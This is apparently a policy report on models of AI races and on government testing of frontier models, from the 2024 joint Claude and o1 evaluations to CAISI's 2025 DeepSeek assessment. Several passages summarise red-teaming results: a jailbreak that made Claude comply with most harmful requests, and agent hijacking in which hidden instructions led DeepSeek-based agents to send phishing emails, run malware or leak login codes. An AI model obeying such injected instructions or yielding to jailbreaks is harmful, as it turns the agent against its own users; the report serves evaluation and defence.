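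The paper's conclusion that more information increases the danger is therefore too broad. It holds for the step from no information to either private or public information. But in the first row of the table, where enmity is moderate and precautions slow a team down a lot, public information is safer than private, because a team that knows it has a clear lead can be careful without losing it. The authors acknowledge this in the body of the paper and suggest that teams should share more when both capability and enmity are low. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

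Adding competitors can affect risk as much as information does. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when the teams have no information.

### When the weaker side can still win

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but allowed for luck. Two states compete, and the chance that state 1 wins is

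exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.3 ahead on this measure wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1 and 86% of the time when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit the leader becomes certain to win, as in the older model.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions then raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6.

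The change comes from how quickly states restore their precautions when luck plays a larger part. Two states that know they are equally strong have a strong reason to cut corners when the slightest edge decides the race, but much less reason when it doesn't. Under private information, the risk comes largely from weak states that suspect they are behind, and these states restore their precautions more slowly. The no-information case is still at least as safe as private information, however much a small edge matters.

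Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap to a capable leader | Large gap to a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South African nuclear programme: lower risk | Missile race of the 1950s: higher risk |
| Public information | Space race: higher risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

South Africa built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, partly because other countries did not know how far it had got. Sputnik, in contrast, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. During the "missile gap" scare, American officials wrongly thought they were far behind and built more missiles.

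These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak tests of the model. The authors picked them as illustrations, and the cases differ in hostility, secrecy and the size of the gap all at once. In the missile case, the outcome the authors describe is a larger arsenal, while the model predicts the chance of an accident.

It is also hard to say how decisive an AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues link high decisiveness to certainty about how effort turns into progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish, and it was spending heavily and in secret. AI developers who scale up a familiar kind of model may be closer to the 1942 case. Later measurements put the best Chinese models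 only months behind American ones, so the race may be both close and decisive. In the formal model, publicity is most dangerous under those conditions. But a gap of a few months in test scores may not decide the competition between two countries, particularly if it has no end point.

### Assumptions that change the answer

Both models rule out agreements and treat the race as a single event. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate as safety research advances. A firm can hold back because it expects its rival to do the same, and can start racing if the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

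This kind of restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh examined what happens when a model stays hidden for some time before its release. A firm can use the delay to build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, and embedding outside evaluators in the firms could shorten it. Knowing a rival's progress lowers the danger here because the firms can punish a breach, whereas it often raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, where they cannot.

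Another simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, both states became less careful, because each received less of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI, since a developer in second place also trains and releases models.

The effect of a large gap is less settled than the historical table suggests. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Stafford's team that a wider gap increases the risk when rivals are very hostile. News that a rival is far behind would then be reassuring only if hostility was limited.

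A government that tests its own companies' models also cannot be in the no-information case, because it learns from the tests how capable they are. Taken literally, the two race models are an argument against any testing, because a state that learns its own strength moves from the safest case to a more dangerous one. They reach this result partly because they leave out the other purpose of testing.

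### Knowing how dangerous the technology is

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut precautions. Its three cases differ only in what teams know about capability. A government that publishes a test may also change what its rivals believe about the danger, which can have the opposite effect to changing what they know about capability.

If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, but both teams believe that cutting precautions is only half as dangerous as it really is, the follower becomes more willing to take risks and the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.3. It falls no further because a follower 0.3 behind cannot overtake a leader at that level, even with no precautions. The true risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. Correcting the mistake would bring it back to 40%, even though both teams already knew who was ahead. At enmity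 1, the correction would not change the risk, because the leader would choose a safety level of 0.3 either way.

Fudenberg and Koh give a more general version of this result. The outcome depends on the danger of a race, how fast safety research advances (*g*), how much a firm's own progress raises its profits (α) and how much its rival's progress lowers them (β). When the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), constant racing is an equilibrium but permanent restraint is not. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either race or hold back, and above (1 − *g*)α constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Evidence that convinced both firms that the danger was 1.1 instead of 0.4 would therefore give them a selfish reason to slow down. But the evidence has to arrive in time, because the leader may keep racing if capability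 is already far beyond the safety threshold.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that choose between racing and pausing. Whether a pause is in a state's interest depends partly on how bad it thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be.

People do not always hold back when they know something is dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that in a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

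Evidence that an AI model is dangerous can also show how powerful it is. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the argument for racing assumes that states know superintelligence could give them a decisive military advantage, and a state that didn't know this would have no motive to race. When a report shows that a model can break into hardened networks, a rival's military also learns how useful such a model would be.

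Readers learn mainly who leads from a comparative score, and mainly about danger from an account of AI agents attacking real organisations during a test. They learn about both when a model crosses a threshold for cyber ability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this combination with a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning helps defenders, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research.

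In Ding's numerical example, the rival at first expects a benefit of 2.2 from speeding up and a cost of 3.6, so it keeps its planned pace. Proof of the danger raises the expected cost to 6. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the same proof raises the expected benefit to 7, and the rival now gains by speeding up.

This effect can be weaker when laboratories choose whether to warn. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from a faster rival and stay silent more often, so a voluntary warning is weaker evidence of progress. With a fairly generous reward for reporting, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. When laboratories can also report confidentially to a narrower group of defenders, the figure drops to 8%, and reporting reduces the overall accident risk more than six times as much.

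A government that published every dangerous finding would lose the benefit of that selection. In Ding's example, the chance of an accident after such a finding is 10% if nobody acts. Publication prompts defences that lower the risk by 3 percentage points, but it also makes the rival certain to speed up, which adds 4, so the risk rises to 11%. A confidential warning to the narrower group of defenders lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and the ranking of the options depends on how much the rival fears an accident. If the confirmed danger reduced the rival's payoff from speeding up by 5 units instead of 3, the rival would no longer gain by doing so, and publication would cut the risk to 7%.

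## 2023 to early 2025: The first confidential government tests of company models

When governments began testing frontier models in 2023, they had few specialists and no legal power to demand access. They published some findings, shared others only with the developers, and kept the nuclear findings secret. The models are long obsolete, and their scores are now useful mainly as evidence of what governments chose to reveal.

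### How governments gained access

In June 2023 the British department for science and technology employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That November Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the subject. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to work together on safety evaluations. China signed the declaration but did not join the agreement on testing.

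By May 2024 Britain's new AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute had already tested one frontier model before its release. The finance minister mentioned this test in the Budget, but the institute did not name the model or give any results in its progress report. It did publish headline results for several models already on the market, which it tested in April 2024. These results covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour.

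The American institute, now CAISI, grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with it in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandums set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner.

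These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A company unhappy with how the government handled its results could have withheld its next model, which probably gave officials a reason to be careful about what they published. Access nevertheless widened. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work that began with consultations and grew into continuing tests at several stages of a model's development. The US government renegotiated the agreements in May 2026.

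### The joint reports on Claude and o1

The two institutes published their first joint reports on pre-deployment tests in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. Both companies received the initial findings before releasing their models. The institutes published the Claude report 28 days after the model's release and the o1 report 13 days after.

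Most tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran its proposed command in an isolated environment, returned the output and repeated the cycle. In the hacking tasks, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target system. The testers counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

The main scores below come from two reports, one on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and one on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In each, the testers compared the new model with several others, and the table gives the best score among the comparison models.

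| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best other model, November | o1 | Best other model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
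| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The machine learning score runs from 0% for an unimproved model to 100% for the best human result. On UK AISI's difficulty scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cyber security.

o1's main advance was in cryptography. It solved every public hacking challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. Otherwise it performed roughly on a par with them, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

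In biology, the US institute used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. With software tools, Claude did slightly better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, but it was much weaker on laboratory protocols. o1 matched the experts at planning complex cloning experiments when the testers took its most common answer across 20 trials.

The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards and published the results. With a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed against the previous version, the upgraded model complied with 77.8% of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. The jailbreak barely affected the model's ability. Claude scored 60.1% on a hard science test with it and 60.6% without it. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment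 Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

Because the institutes published their methods, readers could see how unstable some of the scores were. Claude solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%) in November and six of 13 (46%) in December. Its score on the machine learning test fell from 57% to at most 49% after the US testers changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. An analyst who compared one model's November score with another's December score could easily have mistaken a change in the test for a difference between the models.

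Readers could also catch a mistake. The summary of US AISI and UK AISI's report on o1 lists the model's score on the apprentice-level tasks as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's overview both list it as 36%. At 46%, o1 ties with the best other model, but at 36% it trails by ten points. If the report had been secret, only the few officials with access could have noticed the discrepancy.

### What the institutes left out

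UK AISI tested both models in biology and withheld the results. Both reports contain the statement that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", with no reason given. The American questions covered ordinary research skills, not biological weapons, so neither government told the public how well the models could answer questions about such weapons.

The institutes gave their jailbreaks labels such as "Known Attack #1" and did not explain how to carry them out. This let them warn the public that the safeguards were weak without giving attackers a method. UK AISI similarly published scores for all 47 of its hacking tasks, 32 of which it had developed privately, but described only a few of them.

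Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might be able to do in real operations. This part of the exercise most resembled an intelligence judgement. The published results include the model's scores but not the experts' opinions.

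Most of the British tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and none was at the level of a state's hackers. The institutes therefore had evidence that the models had modest hacking ability, but could not measure how far the models were from the most dangerous level. The institutes also declined to say whether either model was safe to release.

The companies published less about these tests than the governments did. OpenAI noted in o1's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that both institutes had tested o1, but it did not include their evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* likewise mentions the joint testing of Claude.

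The two reports had little value to a foreign government as intelligence about national capability. Both models were already on public sale when the reports appeared, so a rival could test them itself. Every model in the comparisons was American, so the reports gave no evidence about any other country's position. The institutes also cautioned that their comparisons were unreliable, partly because they had tuned their software to some models more than others and had not adjusted for cost.

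### Nuclear weapons knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its staff tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment. The public first learned of the testing seven months later, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

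Anthropic disclosed which agency was involved, when the work began and which models it covered. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and had moved on to testing the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the company withheld the findings because they were sensitive, so the public did not learn what the NNSA had asked, whether Claude had given dangerous answers or how it compared with other models. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

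Nuclear weapons design information is secret by default under the Restricted Data rule, so the law allowed little openness about the tests. The test questions may be sensitive too, because if an expert asks a model about a particular step in making a weapon, a reader can infer that the step is difficult or important.

The secret tests nevertheless led to a safeguard that Anthropic described publicly. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company's staff. In 2025, Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two groups.

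The NNSA could not show Anthropic all its classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not want to show the NNSA its users' conversations. They therefore tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

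These percentages imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations could quite easily make no errors on those 80. In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

The classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on part of its real traffic. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

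For the classifier, the government shared enough information to help one developer protect its model, but did not publish what the tests had found. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders still cannot judge how serious the original problem was, or whether the NNSA's list covers the most important dangers.

### The national security memorandum of October 2024

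While the joint tests were under way, the Biden administration was deciding which agencies should test models in secret. Biden divided the work among them on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25.

| Field | Responsible agencies | Type of testing | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
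| Cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary and unclassified | Tests of at least two models before release, within 180 days |
| Offensive cyber operations | NSA | Classified | Ability to test within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test within 120 days, first evaluations within 180 |
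| Chemical and biological threats | Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and the US institute | Classified | Plan for future tests within 210 days, Energy Department pilot within 270 |

Energy Department officials were to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more dangerous. They also had to advise the President on any steps needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. The plan for the chemical and biological tests had to include precautions so that nobody would mistake the work for a weapons programme. A rival that learned only that a government was secretly testing AI on biological weapons would have some reason to suspect such a programme.

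The memorandum required every agency that tested models to send its results to the US institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The institute also had to summarise its findings for the President at least once a year, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear tests. The section on testing did not require any agency to publish its results.

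Biden's instructions to the intelligence agencies dealt mainly with foreign threats to American AI. The National Security Council's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend ways to better identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and related industries such as chip-making. The Director's office also had to find the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power might disrupt or compromise.

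The public text did not require the agencies to estimate how capable foreign models were. The closest task to a net assessment was a study of the American private sector's competitive advantages in chips, capital, skilled workers and computing power, which the President's chief economic adviser had to coordinate. A classified annex covered countering adversaries' use of AI and may have contained further instructions.

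President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and objected that it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

Trump's public text has no equivalent of the rule that agencies send their test results to the institute within 30 days. But it is more direct about foreign AI. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness, and the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies where appropriate.

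### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the Commerce Department created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with the US institute in the chair. Its first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
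- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The taskforce was to coordinate research and testing in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Staff from several of its member agencies worked on the o1 test. According to NIST, experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the cyber evaluations, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

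As chair, the institute, which published many of its results, worked closely with agencies that rarely publish theirs. This gave civilian testers access to expertise they lacked, but some of what they learned from those agencies might be information they could not publish.

### Why some results became public

Secrecy depended largely on the subject. The nuclear findings stayed secret, while the institutes published most of their scores for hacking, software and reasoning. The Americans published their biology results, but UK AISI did not. It did not say that its biology findings were classified, so they may have been unclassified but unpublished.

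Another possible explanation is that the US institute's published hacking and biology scores came from benchmarks that anyone could download, so secrecy would have protected very little. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes went further and tested an open-weight model from Meta on three public benchmarks. NIST said the purpose was to learn how to run joint tests, not to produce new findings. But the use of public questions cannot explain every published score, because UK AISI also published scores from hacking tasks that it had written privately.

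The hacking scores were also easy to publish because they were not very alarming. The strongest models failed on most tasks that a junior professional could handle. The decision to publish would have been harder if a model had matched a state's hackers. Biden's memorandum already provided for unclassified hacking tests at the institute and classified ones at the NSA.

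## 2025: The United States publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek

The joint tests of late 2024 compared American models only with one another. On 20 January 2025, about a month after the second report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 is open-weight, so anyone could download it. The American and British institutes had just tested OpenAI's o1. R1 appeared to match o1 at a fraction of the cost per token, according to an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

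Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek* recounts that people in the technology industry called this the "Sputnik moment" for AI, and that President Trump called it a wake-up call for American companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump also welcomed DeepSeek's innovations because they promised to make AI cheaper.

Some commentators concluded that American export controls on advanced chips had failed, or had even pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Fortune that it was too early to judge. Bresnick said the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and could take another year or two to have a real effect.

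Private security companies published the first tests. By the end of January, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), Palo Alto Networks had found DeepSeek's guardrails fairly easy to bypass, and Enkrypt AI had found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write malware and other insecure code. A third company, Wiz, had found a DeepSeek database exposed online containing users' chat histories. The fault was in DeepSeek's own service, so it did not affect people who ran the model on their own machines. The US government published its evaluation eight months later.

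### A new name and new tasks

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The House Science Committee (2026) says Lutnick changed the institute's responsibilities as well as its name, and describes CAISI as a tester of the most advanced American and foreign models.

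NIST lists CAISI's duties, which include developing and running evaluations with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others. The centre also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for American dominance of international standards. Because CAISI promotes American industry while evaluating both countries' models, it has a reason to prefer some results to others, and readers need enough detail to check its work.

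By July, State and Commerce Department officials were testing Chinese models for political bias. They asked the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and judged how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

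Later that month came the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Several of its tasks concern foreign models:

- CAISI should assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
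- It should look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden functions that an outsider can trigger.
- It should study how far Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations".
- The intelligence agencies, CAISI and other bodies should collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security.
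- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should regularly compare how far American and rival national security establishments have adopted AI. The plan calls these comparisons net assessments.

CAISI thus had a role in both public testing and secret intelligence. The White House's instruction to publish covered only the study of political bias, and the words "as appropriate" meant that even this could be withheld. CAISI also published scores for hacking ability and cost at its own discretion.

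### The models and the tests

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings, and the full report is 69 pages long.

The testers chose three DeepSeek models: the original R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1, the newest and strongest. They compared these with four American models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 were leading closed models, GPT-5-mini was a smaller and cheaper closed model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight, like DeepSeek's models.

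CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Many were public, including the software test SWE-bench Verified and the science test GPQA, but CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' services. They could do this only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three models.

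CAISI's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* adds that the centre did not endorse any of the models.

### Does American AI "dominate"?

Lutnick was much less cautious. In a statement included in NIST's announcement, the Secretary said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Readers can compare this claim with the scores on eight of the performance benchmarks, which CAISI reprinted that December in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

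| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
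| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

An American model has the best score in every row. V3.1 trails the leader by 30 points or more in the two cyber tests, where "far behind" is a fair description. It trails by 14 points in one mathematics contest and by about one point in general knowledge.

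The word "dominates" describes GPT-5 better than American AI as a whole. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model tested that people could download and run themselves, on six of the eight tests. It also beat Opus 4 on three, although Opus 4 was about three months older.

NIST wrote in its summary that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber work. This percentage is relative to DeepSeek's score and is easy to misread as a difference in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 scored 12 percentage points higher and solved 22% more tasks. By the same relative measure, the leading American model solved over 80% more tasks on each of the cyber tests in the table.

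CAISI had found the best American model ahead on "almost every benchmark", but Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported that American companies led on all of them. The article also noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, that same week, so the comparison was already slightly out of date.

The scores are weak evidence for a net assessment, which would also have to cover unreleased models and computing power. They show that in late summer 2025 the best available American model was much better at hacking than the best available DeepSeek model, and moderately better at most other tasks.

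### Price

Perhaps the most surprising finding was that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, since low prices were a large part of DeepSeek's appeal. CAISI compared V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, which performed about as well, and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks.

This method is better than comparing list prices, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. According to Ticong, the totals included retries and tool use.

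NIST announced that DeepSeek trailed "U.S. models" in performance, cost and security, but the American model that beat it on cost, GPT-5-mini, only roughly matched V3.1's performance. A buyer who wanted GPT-5's hacking or mathematics scores would have to pay GPT-5's prices.

Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* describes two further problems that critics raised. CAISI used the prices that companies charge for access over the internet, but users can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Whether that is cheaper depends on how heavily an organisation uses the model, and a test based on published prices cannot show the difference.

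Another problem is that CAISI's cost finding, though probably right for the models it tested, may have stopped being true for DeepSeek's newest model in the week it was published. DeepSeek's newest models cost less than half as much as their predecessors for the same performance, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If a task cost $1 on DeepSeek's V3.1 and 65 cents on GPT-5-mini, a newer DeepSeek model that used the same number of tokens as V3.1 at half the price would do it for 50 cents, less than GPT-5-mini.

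The cost finding did not hold for later models. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in May 2026, NIST reported that the model was the cheaper option on five of seven benchmarks. By that August, DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). These are list prices, however, the kind of measure that CAISI's method was meant to improve on.

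### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI tested safeguards against agent hijacking and jailbreaks. In agent hijacking, an outsider turns an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent will read while doing an ordinary task, such as sorting email. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards.

CAISI tested for hijacking with AgentDojo, a public testing system built at ETH Zurich. According to NIST's earlier account of its methods, AgentDojo simulates four settings in which people might use an agent: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking. Agents running on R1-0528, the DeepSeek model most resistant to hijacking, were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulations, some of the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login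 details.

A ratio of 12 could describe common failures or very rare ones. Ticong reports that, in one kind of attack, agents using R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. An office that gave an R1 agent access to its accounts would be taking a serious risk, at least if attackers targeted the office.

The figure of 12 comes from a comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4. The full report also covers gpt-oss, which "matched or exceeded" the robustness of every DeepSeek model, so the gap between the American and Chinese open-weight models could be much smaller than the headline suggests.

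In the jailbreak test, the researchers made plainly malicious requests and used a well-known technique to get around the models' refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The open American model, gpt-oss, did clearly better than DeepSeek in this test, since according to the full report neither it nor the closed American models helped with a majority of the requests.

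CAISI's result is good evidence that DeepSeek had neglected basic protections. But the developers of the American models had probably seen the jailbreak technique before, and a skilled attacker with a new one might have had far more success against those models than the 8% suggests. UK AISI's own jailbreak had worked far better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

Open weights complicate the comparison. A company that hosts a closed model can filter requests and answers, so a test of GPT-5 or Opus 4 through its maker's service may measure those filters as well as the model. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets only the model, and can add their own filters or retrain it to remove whatever protections it has.

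CAISI acknowledged in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) that users can circumvent the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves. So gpt-oss's better jailbreak score offers little protection against a determined criminal. The score is more useful to a business building an ordinary product that should refuse dangerous requests from the start.

Others can also strengthen an open-weight model's safeguards. Ticong mentions that the Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

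### Communist Party narratives

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. No standard test of this existed, so CAISI made its own. It asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for specific claims that the party promotes.

The rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party positions in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore around four times theirs in Chinese and perhaps twice theirs in English. Someone who asks about China only occasionally, and in English, would seldom notice the difference.

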